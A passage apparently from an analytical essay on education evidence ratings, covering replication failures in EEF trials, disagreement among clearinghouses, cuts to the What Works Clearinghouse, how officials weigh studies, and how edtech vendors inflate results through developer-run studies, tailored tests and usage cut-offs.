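The EEF often tests a programme first in an "efficacy" trial, usually under good conditions, and then in a larger "effectiveness" trial under everyday conditions. In Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's data, the average effect was 0.05 SD in efficacy trials and 0.01 SD in effectiveness trials. These effects are small for programmes that had mostly looked promising beforehand, although only 23 outcomes came from effectiveness trials.

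Results for individual programmes were much the same. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF)'s *When does an EEF-funded project become promising?* describes three programmes, Catch Up Numeracy, Catch Up Literacy and Grammar for Writing, that had done well in their first trials. None repeated the gain in its larger trial, and the EEF took all three off its list of promising projects. According to the EEF's *Testing testing testing*, pupils in the first trial of Switch-on, a reading programme, made the equivalent of three months' extra progress, but pupils in the second trial made no extra progress.

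The arithmetic above predicts smaller gains in second trials even if every teacher follows the manual perfectly, so a disappointing follow-up doesn't show that the schools did anything wrong. The usual explanation, that schools deliver a programme less faithfully once it spreads, may well also be part of the reason, since Switch-on's developers delivered the training themselves in the first trial. *Making Every Study Count* (Kim, 2019) describes null results as common in follow-ups to successful trials and uses case studies from literacy to examine why.

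Some gains hold up in later trials. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Five new evaluation reports added to the evidence base* describes a science programme whose pupils made two extra months of progress in a second trial, run in more schools and under everyday conditions. The Nuffield Early Language Intervention has also remained effective, but Sims, Anders and colleagues in *Experimental education research* count it as one of only two EEF programmes with a consistent impact.

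Sims and colleagues also looked at EEF trials published up to 2025 and found that they had become no more precise. One trial, of a teacher-training programme, Embedding Formative Assessment, estimated a gain of 0.10 SD, roughly twice the average, but its margin of error ran from −0.01 to 0.21, so it couldn't quite rule out no effect.

Other collections of studies report slightly better results, partly because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, found a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD in randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries, with larger effects in small studies. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36 percent of the effects in education trials with standardised tests were below 0.05 SD, and thought publication bias was hiding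 many more failures.

If precision matters this much, a small randomised trial may not always deserve to outrank a large quasi-experiment. Sims and colleagues argue that quasi-experiments are often the better guide for programmes already in wide use. They cite a comparison covering 14 English primary-school programmes, in which estimates from matching similar schools were typically off by only 0.03 standard deviations because of selection bias.

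Suppose a matched study covers 20,000 pupils in 200 schools, half of which chose the tutor. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, and past scores explain half of the variation both between and within schools, the standard error is about 0.033 SD. Including a typical selection bias of 0.03 brings the likely error to about 0.045, still well below the 0.076 of the 350-pupil trial. Under the ESSA tiers, the small trial would still rank higher. This argument holds only when schools choose the product and good records of past scores exist. It does not apply to studies that compare keen users with reluctant ones, because selection among individual pupils is much harder to correct.

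### What a tier is worth to a buyer

Among the sound i3 evaluations, development grants had 15 successes and 52 failures, while the upper tiers had about 24 successes and 20 failures. The odds of success were therefore about four times as high for projects with at least moderate prior evidence. Some of that difference comes from the experience, money and larger studies that came with the bigger grants, so a buyer who knows only a product's tier should use a smaller multiplier. Two might be reasonable, though the i3 results provide no way to measure it.

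The starting odds matter just as much. Suppose a district thinks an untested AI tutor has a one in ten chance of raising reading scores, or odds of 1 to 9. If a strong or moderate rating multiplies the odds by four, they become 4 to 9, a chance of 31 percent. If it only doubles them, the chance is 18 percent. In both cases the rated tutor is much more likely to raise scores than the unrated one, but it probably still won't.

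A district that values a working tutor at $30 per pupil, as in the earlier example, should therefore pay at most $3 for the untested tutor and between about $5 and $9 for the rated one. A maker that spends $20 per pupil on a working tutor still can't sell it at those prices. The district would have to be two-thirds sure that the tutor works before it paid $20, and raising the probability from one in ten to two-thirds means multiplying the odds by 18. Two independent successes that each multiplied the odds by four would come close, at 16.

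## Whether clearinghouses agreed, kept up and changed what schools bought

Even a rating that quadruples the odds of success is no help if a district can't find one, if it finds two that disagree, or if the person choosing the product doesn't care how the vendor got its result. There is good evidence on how often clearinghouses disagree and on what officials look for in a study, but much less on what schools buy.

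### Disagreement between clearinghouses

Mansi Wadhwa, Jingwen Zheng and Thomas Cook studied the rules of 12 education clearinghouses and compared the ratings that 10 of them had given to 1,359 programmes. *What Does 'Evidence-Based' Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) reports that 83 percent of the programmes had a rating from only one clearinghouse. Fewer than a third of the remaining programmes, about 230 in all, had consistent ratings.

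The clearinghouses agreed that more than 80 percent of the programmes with matching ratings were ineffective. So probably no more than about 15 of the 1,359 programmes were considered effective by two clearinghouses.

Two reviewers who chose at random among three grades (effective, mixed and ineffective) would agree a third of the time. The comparison is rough, because clearinghouses use different scales and some programmes had more than two ratings. Still, a buyer who has read one rating can't safely guess how another clearinghouse rated the same programme.

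Five clearinghouses reviewed Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, a programme in which pupils tutor one another in reading and maths. One recommended it and another called it promising. Two judged the reading and maths versions separately. One of these recommended the maths version, and the other found neither promising. The fifth judged each outcome separately and recommended the programme for some purposes but not others.

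None of the five necessarily made a mistake. In the earlier example of the AI reading tutor, a study that matched only pupils with complete scores could be rated "moderate" by one clearinghouse and "promising" by another, because their rules differ. According to EdCentral's summary of the comparison, all 12 clearinghouses prefer randomised trials but differ on how to judge whether a trial was run well enough to earn the top grade. They differ even more over quasi-experiments, and they give different weight to independent replication and to whether the benefits last. Sparks adds that they have different rules on which outcomes count, how many pupils a study needs and how long it must run.

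These differences matter most when there is little evidence. A ten-week minimum removes all the evidence for a product whose only study lasted nine weeks, but losing one study hardly matters for a product with 20. Jean Stockard, a professor emerita at the University of Oregon, found that half of the WWC's intervention reports rested on a single study. She also examined more than 120 studies of Reading Mastery, a widely used literacy programme, and found that reviews gave more consistent and precise results when they included evidence from outside randomised trials.

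A common standard would remove some of the disagreement, but not everyone wants one. Bill Daggett founded the Successful Practices Network, which runs one of the clearinghouses in the comparison. He told Sparks that a strict definition of evidence tends to leave out skills such as critical thinking and collaboration, which written tests measure badly. He conceded that having trained people score pupils against a rubric instead is always somewhat subjective.

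Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook concluded that the idea of "evidence-based" is of limited use, since the bodies paid to identify evidence-based programmes can't agree on which ones they are. Their criticism of the phrase is fair, but it is too harsh when applied to the ratings. The i3 grants with stronger prior evidence did better, and the department had judged that evidence by one set of rules. A district learns very little from a vendor's statement that its tutor is "evidence-based". A "strong" rating from a named clearinghouse is more useful because the district can look up what the rating required.

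### What never gets a review

Sample-size calculations give some support to Gordon's worry that ratings favour whatever is easy to test. Suppose a vendor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.20 SD. To test a tutor for individual pupils, the vendor can randomly assign pupils and needs about 390 in each group. To test a new way of teaching the whole class, it has to randomly assign classes or schools. With 100 pupils per school and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between schools, each group needs about 4,300 pupils in 43 schools. At $30 per pupil, supplying the product costs about $12,000 in the first trial and $129,000 in the second, excluding the evaluators' fees.

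Gordon pointed out in Education Next that trials can also meet political resistance, and that schools object less to one that leaves their ordinary lessons alone. In elementary reading, she found that about half of the programmes rated "strong" on Evidence for ESSA were only for pupils who had fallen behind, while every "promising" one was for the whole class. The maths listings described earlier were similar, and one of the five whole-class maths listings rated "strong" taught social and emotional skills and contained no maths.

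These counts fit her argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that extra help for struggling pupils works better than new whole-class lessons. The lists contain only products that passed, so telling the two explanations apart would require counting the failed trials of each kind of product.

Gordon thought the larger danger was that districts would spend their money helping pupils catch up after weak core lessons and never fix the lessons. She also feared that a district might lose trust and give up on research altogether if a list recommended a product that had already disappointed it or left out one its teachers valued.

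### Clearinghouses that closed

In 2018, the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration shut down its National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP), a large clearinghouse that rated programmes for mental illness and addiction.

Critics had complained that the registry's standards were too low. Developers could nominate their own programmes, often based on their own studies. Dennis Gorman, a public health researcher at Texas A&M University, argued in 2017 that many of the newest entries relied on very little research, some of it by people with a financial interest in the programme. Elinore McCance-Katz, the official who ended the registry, also complained that searches for schizophrenia, or for medication to treat addiction, turned up few or no results, although good treatments existed.

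Letting developers nominate programmes probably contributed to both problems. Someone with a branded course to sell has a reason to apply, but nobody profits from nominating an old therapy that anyone may use. The agency replaced the registry with a library of guidelines and toolkits, which doesn't rate individual programmes.

Other clearinghouses have stopped reviewing studies more quietly. *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* covers ten run by US federal departments. By October 2020 three of them, on employment, family strengthening and teenage pregnancy, were no longer reviewing new studies, but their ratings were still online. A buyer who finds one of these ratings may not realise that it leaves out any later trial in which the programme failed. The English reading programme Switch-on, for example, did well in its first trial but not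 in its second, and a clearinghouse that had stopped reviewing studies between the two would still be recommending it.

### The cuts to the WWC

The same thing nearly happened to the WWC. In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), cancelled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, which has always relied on outside firms for most of its work. DOGE valued the contracts at $881 million, but FutureEd pointed out that the savings were probably much smaller because many projects were nearly finished and mostly paid for.

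The administration didn't publish a detailed list of cancellations, but people familiar with the programmes said they included the WWC, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). The Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* describes one cancelled contract, a $23.3 million award to Abt Associates that began on 15 January 2025 and ended on 10 February. Chalkbeat's *Crucial research halted as DOGE abruptly terminates Education Department contracts* (2025) reports that the research organisation MDRC also lost a contract to help evaluators whose studies go into the clearinghouse.

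Abt was to advise the outside evaluators of projects funded by Education Department grants, much as it had for i3. Without that advice, more evaluators will probably make avoidable mistakes, such as losing too many pupils from one group, and a clearinghouse won't be able to use their trials, however well staffed it is.

The WWC itself kept working, and the department restored some contracts after research groups sued. But Tabbye Chavous of the American Educational Research Association told APM Reports (2025) that most of the institute's research and data work had not restarted. One revived study examined systems that warn schools when a pupil is in trouble, and its contractors found that the specialist who had overseen their contract was gone. In August 2026 Education Week reported that research grants were starting again, on fewer topics and with the researchers organised into "hubs".

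### The advice to stop rating products

In May 2025 the department had brought in Amber Northern of the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, which Education Week describes as right-leaning, to advise on what the Institute of Education Sciences (IES) should become. IES released her report, *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences*, in February 2026. It drew on more than 230 written comments and conversations with nearly 400 people.

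It is respectful of the institute's research but blunt about the WWC. The clearinghouse has lost users over the years, though the report gives no figures. Its more comprehensive reviews can take up to three years. The website is hard to navigate, and many people now ask an AI system or a search engine instead. The WWC also needs several studies of the same product, but researchers would rather study something new than repeat someone else's trial. An education technology leader told Northern that the WWC was "a nice construct" but "never really informed my work".

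In the three years a comprehensive review takes, the maker of an AI tutor will probably replace the model inside it. Checking a single study evidently doesn't take years, since the WWC was finishing more than 50 reviews a month while the report was being prepared.

Northern recommended that the WWC stop reviewing individual studies and products as they come up and concentrate on practice guides, which advise teachers on how to teach something. Many of the people she consulted thought the guides were the most useful thing the WWC produced, and Gordon recommends them too, partly because following one doesn't require buying anything. AI would summarise the research on a topic once there was enough of it, and staff would then decide which studies deserved a full review. That seems sensible, since much of a reviewer's job is applying written rules to written reports.

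Although practice guides improve teaching, they don't show a district whether a particular tutor works, so they don't solve Akerlof's problem of buyers being unable to tell good products from bad ones. A guide might recommend that teachers have pupils break words into sounds, and the vendor of almost any reading tutor could say that its product does that. The district would then have an argument that the tutor should work, which is roughly what the bottom tier requires, but no evidence that it does.

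The report offers two partial answers. Other organisations could use the WWC's criteria to vet popular products, as some already do. That would cover more products, but ten clearinghouses already disagree, so it would help buyers only if the new reviewers applied the same rules. The report also recommends that the WWC publish its data in a form that other software can read, so that purchasing websites could show evidence ratings next to products. This is a good idea, but it conflicts with the main recommendation, because if the WWC stops reviewing products, those websites will show ratings that nobody is updating.

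The case for keeping the reviews is mostly that these buyers need them. Experts told The 74, an education news site, that weakening the WWC could leave district leaders unable to judge what they are offered in a market worth billions of dollars. The federal rules for the top tiers also depend on the WWC's standards. But the 2002 law that created the institute doesn't mention the WWC by name, so a future administration could probably end it without asking Congress.

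The reviews seem worth keeping, but declining use is a serious objection to spending more on them. Use may be declining because the website is bad, in which case a better one would help, or because buyers don't much want what the WWC produces.

### What officials look for in a study

Several experiments have tested how officials weigh evidence, and they agree that research design, on which the ESSA tiers are based, has little influence.

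Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, surveyed 2,079 employees of American school districts and state education agencies. Each saw five pairs of imaginary studies of charter schools and chose from each pair the one that would be more useful for a decision in their own area. The studies varied randomly in design, number of pupils, number of sites, and the poverty, racial mix and location of the schools. Nakajima left out the results so that nobody could favour a study for reaching the conclusion they wanted.

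The officials preferred large studies. Raising the sample from 500 pupils to 2,000 made them 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study, and using ten sites instead of one added 14.0 points. They also preferred studies of schools like their own. Each percentage point of difference in poverty between the study's schools and theirs made them about 0.3 points less likely to choose it, so officials in a suburban district would be much less likely to choose a trial from a poor city. But they had no significant preference for a randomised design over a correlational one, even though ESSA had put randomised studies in its first tier and correlational studies in its third five years earlier.

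One possible reason is that Nakajima described the designs in plain words and didn't label them. One study compared pupils who attended charter schools with pupils who did not, and the other compared pupils who won a place by lottery with pupils who lost. To prefer the second, officials had to see for themselves why a lottery matters. They were 1.3 points more likely to choose it for each question they got right on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning.

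Telling officials how a study was designed doesn't seem to help much, though. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, told some of the officials it surveyed that a study was a randomised trial, and they were no more likely than the others to change their minds. In *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), an experiment with American local officials, programmes backed by a randomised experiment were only 2.2 points more likely to be recommended than programmes tested with a focus group, and that difference could have been due to chance.

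Spohn and colleagues questioned 1,713 city and county employees in November 2025. Each compared four pairs of imaginary programmes for problems such as evictions or youth crime on 15 features, this time including the programmes' results. The results mattered far more than any other feature.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on officials' choices in Nakajima | Effect on officials' choices in Spohn and colleagues |
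|---|---|---|
| Randomised instead of a weaker design | Not significant | +2.2 points, not significant |
| Larger sample | +10.9 points (500 to 2,000) | +3.2 points (20 to 5,000) |
| Large effect instead of none | Not shown to officials | +28 points |
| Statistically significant result | Not shown to officials | +4.2 points |
| Favourable political conditions | Not tested | +8.9 points |
| Fits existing staff, budget or programmes | Not tested | +5.4 points |

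Sample size mattered much less in the second experiment. The two surveys differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that officials who can see a result stop considering how it was produced. Spohn and colleagues found signs of this. Officials rated the same kind of study as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, and they gave a large effect from a focus group as much weight as one from an experiment.

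Choosing the product with the largest reported effect is especially harmful in education because small trials that find a significant benefit tend to exaggerate it. An official who does this can choose a vendor whose small trial overstated the benefit over a rival with a better product and an accurate estimate.

Officials were also over ten percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points or standard deviations. If a tutor raises the share of pupils who pass a reading test from 20 to 25 percent, its vendor can truthfully call that a 25 percent improvement, which sounds much better than a gain of five percentage points.

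Only 0.7 percent of the people whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and Nakajima found her sample through an organisation that offers online training. People who volunteer for a survey about research, or for training, are probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues. If so, the typical official may care even less about design than these participants did.

Officials reasonably want local evidence and ask whether they have the staff to run a programme, but clearinghouses and researchers often don't provide that information. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to read 15,995 documents from 27 clearinghouses and found that about 88 percent described the evaluation method. Only about 30 percent gave the programme's cost, and fewer than 2 percent reported a replication. The model may have misread some documents, but such errors are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

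Development officials also put a high value on local knowledge. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports a choice experiment with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Officials would accept a programme that raised school enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than that in total. Officials put a similar value, 6.4 points, on an impact evaluation if it came from the same country.

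### Whether evidence changes minds

In a second experiment, Nakajima asked the same American officials to predict how much charter schools raised maths scores in a poor city district. Their average guess was 0.03 SD. The description was based on Boston, where the measured effect was 0.22 SD.

She then divided them at random into four groups. The first received no information, and the second saw fellow officials' guess of 0.04 SD. The third saw researchers' estimate of 0.25 SD from earlier lottery studies. The fourth saw the same estimate with a short, plain explanation of how a lottery makes the comparison fair. Everyone could then revise their prediction, and they made a new prediction six weeks later.

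Nakajima measured how far people moved from their first guess towards the researchers' estimate. Those who saw only the estimate moved 35.5 percent of the way at first, but after six weeks they were only 7.2 percent of the way there. Those who also read a few sentences explaining the lottery moved 34.3 percent at first and were still 20.2 percent of the way there after six weeks, nearly three times as far. An official who started at 0.03 would therefore end up at about 0.05 with the estimate alone and about 0.07 with the explanation, both still far below the researchers' estimate.

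A clearinghouse could copy this with little effort by adding two or three sentences to the page on why the study's comparison was fair. Like the bare estimate, a label such as "strong" comes without that explanation, and a buyer may remember the label better with it.

Better beliefs did not change what the officials recommended. In the follow-up, Nakajima asked them to rank five issues for their own education agency and told them the agency would consider their answers. Those who had seen the explained evidence did not rank charter schools significantly higher than those who had seen nothing, even in districts like the one described. This is a demanding test, since an official can learn that charter schools work and still think something else is more urgent. Evidence might count for more in a narrower decision, such as choosing between two reading tutors.

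Officials also find it hard to judge how much a programme's impact is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked federal employees for the most they would pay for imaginary government programmes. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long the benefits lasted, and whether they affected the final goal or only a step towards it. An official who cared only about impact would pay 10 percent more for a programme with 10 percent more impact, but these employees would pay only about 3 percent more.

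The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact* surveyed 191 people from 22 agencies, out of 1,469 invited. They paid most attention to how long the benefits lasted. They were much less sensitive to how many people a programme reached, and valued a programme that reached 10 percent more people only about 2.4 percent more.

Officials may have good reasons to care about things other than impact, so the 3 percent alone doesn't prove they were mistaken. But Toma and Bell also tested two simple aids. Showing two programmes side by side raised the figure from about 3 percent to about 6, and converting the total cost into a yearly cost for each person helped raised it to about 5. Neither aid changed what the officials valued, and the cost calculation gave them no new facts, so at least part of their indifference to impact came from the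 difficulty of the sums. In a separate sample of 500 members of the public, who were initially less sensitive than the officials, using both aids together roughly doubled the benefit.

School buyers could do the same. Suppose one reading tutor costs $30 per pupil and raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and another costs $10 and raises them by 0.05. A buyer who reads about them on separate web pages would think the first looks twice as good. Comparing them side by side would show that the first costs $3 per hundredth of a standard deviation and the second costs $2.

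Most of these experiments used hypothetical choices, but a project in Brazil studied real ones. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national confederation of municipalities to measure how much local leaders would pay to learn research findings. The leaders valued the findings, and access to evaluations could affect which policies their towns adopted, though Toma and Bell call the effects arguably modest. Evidence can therefore change decisions, at least when someone delivers it directly to the decision-maker.

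### Sending research to schools

A trial in England tested whether sending schools good research is enough. In the spring of 2015, four organisations each sent research-based literacy materials to 2,500 primary schools, while another 2,500 schools received nothing. The schools didn't have to agree to or take part in anything, according to NFER's *Literacy Octopus Dissemination Trial*. The evaluators compared the pupils' English results in the summer of 2016.

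A second trial, with 823 schools, added some light support. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Evidence-based Literacy Support* describes approaches ranging from emailing materials to holding events about putting research into practice. The trial also measured how much teachers used research.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *The Literacy Octopus* found that neither trial raised pupils' attainment, and that teachers in the second used research no more than before. Many education trials that find no effect are too small to detect a modest one, but the first of these was very large. If each school tested 40 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores lay between schools, the trial could reliably have detected a gain of 0.03 SD from any one of the four mailings. Any benefit it missed would have been too small to matter to a school, but might matter to a government because posting a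 booklet costs so little.

The trials can't show which step failed. Teachers may not have opened the materials, they may have read them without changing what they did, or the advice may not have worked. The foundation concluded that schools need more structured help. In Schools Week, Robertson reported on these trials and a third, and described the same lesson as a need for "structured and intensive support". A clearinghouse does even less to reach schools than the mailings did, because it posts its ratings on a website that schools have to find themselves.

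### Whether ESSA changed purchasing

Nobody seems to have measured whether schools buy better-tested products because of ESSA. That would require records of what districts bought before and after 2015, matched to the evidence behind each product, and no national collection of either exists.

The law's wording gives little reason to expect a large effect. *Two Cheers for Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the ESSA provisions barely constrain what states and districts choose. It also argues that people disagree deeply about what schools are for, and that research can't settle those disagreements.

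Two remarks from a long consultation also suggest that schools buy products without evidence that they work. A research professor told Northern that many technology tools are on sale with no evidence behind them. A developer working on a reading tool for children with disabilities said that it wasn't ready but that "schools want to buy it". These remarks may not be typical, but a vendor with an unfinished product would have few customers if districts routinely asked for trials.

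The law's rules would allow a decent test of whether evidence standards change what schools buy. The strict rule for section 1003 money covers schools that a state has picked out for improvement, but not schools that scored slightly better on the state's measures. A researcher could use a regression discontinuity design to compare what schools on either side of the cutoff bought. Because the schools picked out for improvement also get extra money, the researcher would need to compare the share of spending that went to well-tested products, not the total.

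## Whether vendors gamed the ratings

A vendor can make weak evidence look strong by breaking the rules, for instance by inventing test scores or hiding that it dropped pupils from a trial. It can also follow the rules but choose the test, sample or comparison that most favours its product. Or it can overstate the results in its advertising. Favourable study choices are common and well documented, and exaggerated advertising is easy to find. Proven rule-breaking is rare, though that may be because few people check.

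Most vendors had little reason to game the ratings, because few customers asked for evidence. Soleanicov and Hills, in *We still don't have enough evidence in EdTech*, cite a survey in 17 US states in which only 11 percent of teachers and administrators asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product.

### Studies that developers run or pay for

Studies that a product's maker runs or pays for tend to report larger benefits than independent research does, a pattern called the developer effect. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) measured it using reading and maths studies from the WWC's collection. According to the Hechinger Report, which described the design when the work was still a draft, there were 169 studies, some dating back to 1984. The researchers classed 73 as developer studies because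 an inventor, distributor or employee took part or because the developer hired someone else to do the work. The other 96 were independent.

In the draft, developers' studies showed gains about 70 percent larger on average than independent studies did. That alone doesn't prove bias, since companies willing to pay for a study may sell better products. So the researchers also compared studies of the same product, which was possible for 18 products. In the final paper, the developers' results were 1.7 times the independent ones, after adjusting for other features of the studies and programmes. If independent researchers found that the AI reading tutor raised scores by 0.10 SD, its maker's studies would typically find 0.17 SD.

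A buyer could correct for this by dividing a developer's result by 1.7, which turns 0.20 SD into about 0.12. The buyer shouldn't also apply the full discount for promising results from small trials, because both discounts partly correct for the same missing failures.

Any such correction depends on knowing who funded each study. Rebecca Wolf, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that studies didn't always disclose developer funding, and that finding out often meant contacting the researchers. Few school administrators would do that.

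Because all these studies were in the WWC's collection, most of what inflated them was probably allowed by its rules or invisible to its reviewers. Wolf suspected some fraud, but not "across the board". Wolf asked researchers who had heard the results whether they were surprised, and all of them said no.

### Why developers report larger gains

Unpublished failures could account for the whole difference. Suppose the tutor's true effect is 0.10 SD and its maker runs many trials, each with a standard error of 0.10 SD. If the maker publishes only the better half of the results, the published results will average 0.18 SD, even though every published trial is honest.

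Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results more often than independent researchers. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the outcome, while a company can call its failed trial a pilot and never publish it. Jacob, in *A Framework for Learning From Null Results*, thinks the studies catalogued by the WWC probably have a substantial "file drawer" problem, meaning that failures go unpublished. Around half of the randomised trials of maths and literacy programmes that met WWC standards found no effect. The share was about three-quarters in the commissioned trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected, which were published whatever the result. Unpublished failures would explain the gap, but commissioned trials also tend to test programmes on a larger scale, where effects are usually smaller.

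ESSA doesn't require vendors to publish their failed trials. Registering a trial in advance makes a failure harder to hide, and the Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened a registry for this purpose in 2018.

Developers also choose the test, so they can pick one that covers material only their own pupils have practised. Robert Slavin gave examples in HuffPost, such as a vocabulary test built from the words a programme teaches. He also described a subtler problem, that a test taken on a computer can favour pupils who have spent the year practising on one.

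Slavin cited an analysis of the reading and maths studies that the WWC accepted, in which the average effect was 0.52 SD on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 SD on independent tests. Cheung and Slavin's comparison of 645 studies, which is listed in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), found that effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters.

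A developer's test can be reliable and valid but still unfair to pupils who never studied the material. A reliable test gives consistent scores, and a valid one, in the sense used in test manuals, agrees with other tests of the same subject. Researchers often told Slavin that a developer's test should count if it had these two properties, and he disagreed because they don't make it fair. Version 3 of the Evidence for ESSA rules now also requires a developer's test to be fair to these pupils. This formally answers his objection, but reviewers will have to judge fairness case by case.

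The most thorough study of the question is by Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin, who used 373 studies from the WWC with 1,553 effect sizes. As EdCentral explains, they sorted the tests into four groups:

- broad independent tests of a whole subject
- narrow independent tests of particular skills
- tests made by the product's developer
- tests made by the researchers who ran the study

Tests made by developers and researchers showed larger effects than independent tests. Wolf and Harbatkin checked whether this was because programmes were delivered more faithfully in studies that used such tests, the studies were better or worse designed, or the pupils were different. None of these innocent explanations accounted for the gap. The two kinds of test seemed to measure skills that overlapped very little. A school can therefore see a real gain on the vendor's test and still learn almost nothing from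 it about how pupils will do on the state reading test.

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in pupils' answers to individual questions. A tutor that improves reading in general should help its pupils do a little better on most questions, but if it taught the content of a few questions, the gain will be concentrated on those questions. In one trial, leaving out a single question reduced the estimated effect by 40 percent.

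It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Halpin's *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used* found effects of 0.30 SD on researcher-made tests and 0.05 SD on independent ones, and attributed 68 percent of the difference to particular questions. Gilbert and Soland's *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026) used a different method on 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials, and found that allowing for how unevenly the effects were spread across questions reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD.

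Many of these flattering tests came from academics with nothing to sell. People who believe in a programme tend to test what it teaches, whether or not they profit from it, so a matched test is poor evidence of bad faith, though it still helps vendors. *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009) reports that the WWC averaged results on material only the treated pupils had studied with results on material both groups had studied. Results on the material only treated pupils had studied were much larger in every comparison. The WWC's current rule against "overaligned" tests excludes the clearest cases.

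Choosing which pupils to count comes closer to cheating. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, recalled a study that dropped struggling readers from the treatment group if they didn't finish the programme but kept those in the comparison group. Rebecca Wolf found a developer study that excluded some pupils after they had been randomly assigned to the treatment group. Reviewers can mark a study down for such exclusions, as they would for other missing pupils, but only if the authors report them. Otherwise the study gets a better rating than it deserves, and the reviewers probably never find out.

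Another, more flattering explanation is that developers deliver their own products better than anyone else can. The larger gains would then be real, though most schools wouldn't get them. This probably happens sometimes, but a developer's help doesn't guarantee a good result. Straight Talk on Evidence describes a federal randomised trial of a reading programme called Project CRISS. The developer trained and supported the teachers for a full school year, but the comparison group scored slightly higher on an independent reading test.

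### Counting only the pupils who used the product

A usage cut-off also selects the sample, and has shaped some of the best-known claims about educational software. Laurence Holt, an adviser at the education organisation XQ Institute, collected four examples in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). All concern online maths programmes, and each reported gain applies only to pupils who used the programme as its maker recommended.

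| Product | Year of study | Reported gain among pupils with recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 2022 | 0.26 SD |
| i-Ready | 2019 | 0.22 SD |
| DreamBox | 2016 | 0.20 SD |
| IXL | 2023 | 0.14 SD |

Khan Academy, a non-profit, recommends using its software for at least 30 minutes a week. Only 4.7 percent of the pupils in its study did that much. Another 45 percent used it for less than 15 minutes a week, and 41 percent never used it, according to the Fordham Institute's *Accelerating math achievement through customized practice*. The pattern was similar a year later, when 18,009 of the 329,957 pupils in Khan Academy (2023), or 5.5 percent, reached 30 minutes.

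Horn (2024), in *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math*, puts the share at roughly 5 percent in the studies of all four products. Curriculum Associates, which makes i-Ready, has since given much higher figures. In Education Next's *The Practice Problem* (2025), about 60 percent of pupils in the early grades and 40 percent in middle school met the company's recommendation of 30 to 49 minutes a week for half the weeks of the school year. These are the company's own numbers and may not be comparable with the 2019 study, but they suggest that 5 percent isn't inevitable.

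The Khan Academy study was more careful than the earlier invented example of a tutor study with a cut-off. Its researchers adjusted for other differences between pupils and checked scores in subjects other than maths for signs that the heavy users were simply stronger pupils. Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill even used the term "causal effects" in the title of their paper on the same 99 districts, *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*. But nobody assigned pupils to practise for 30 minutes, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for motivation.

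Holt gives other examples of how this selection can happen. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of another maths programme, Zearn, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer parts of the city, although Khan Academy found no such pattern among its own users. Kristen Huff of Curriculum Associates pointed out that the pupils furthest behind often miss time on the software because a teacher is giving them extra help. A usage cut-off would leave many of these pupils out of the treatment group even if nobody intended it.

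Vendors can reasonably argue that a software company can't make a child log in, just as a drug company isn't to blame when patients don't take their pills, a point Holt acknowledges. The DreamBox study found that teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the variation in use than pupils' preferences did. This weakens the objection that heavy users are just keen pupils, but it also raises the possibility that teachers who organise regular practice may be better teachers in other ways.

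Low use can also be the product's fault. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, watched a girl of about 12 click through every possible answer to an algebra question because she didn't know what it was asking, and the software offered no way to look up the word "isolate". In another classroom, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because the software treated them as hints and deducted points for watching them. A study that counts only regular users leaves out children whom the product put off.

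A district also pays for all its pupils. If the 4.7 percent really gained 0.26 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.012 SD, about a fifth of a point on the reading test from the earlier examples. The federal sample-size rule doesn't exclude such a result, because it sets a minimum number of pupils, not a minimum share. In a study of 181,000 pupils, 4.7 percent is about 8,500, far more than the 350 required. Evidence for ESSA excludes such comparisons, but the WWC can accept them, so a vendor that used a cut-off wasn't necessarily breaking any rule.

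### What ordinary use achieved

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, the University of Toronto and Khan Academy, suggests that classes practising on Khan Academy for half an hour a week would gain about a third of the 0.26 SD attributed to that much practice.

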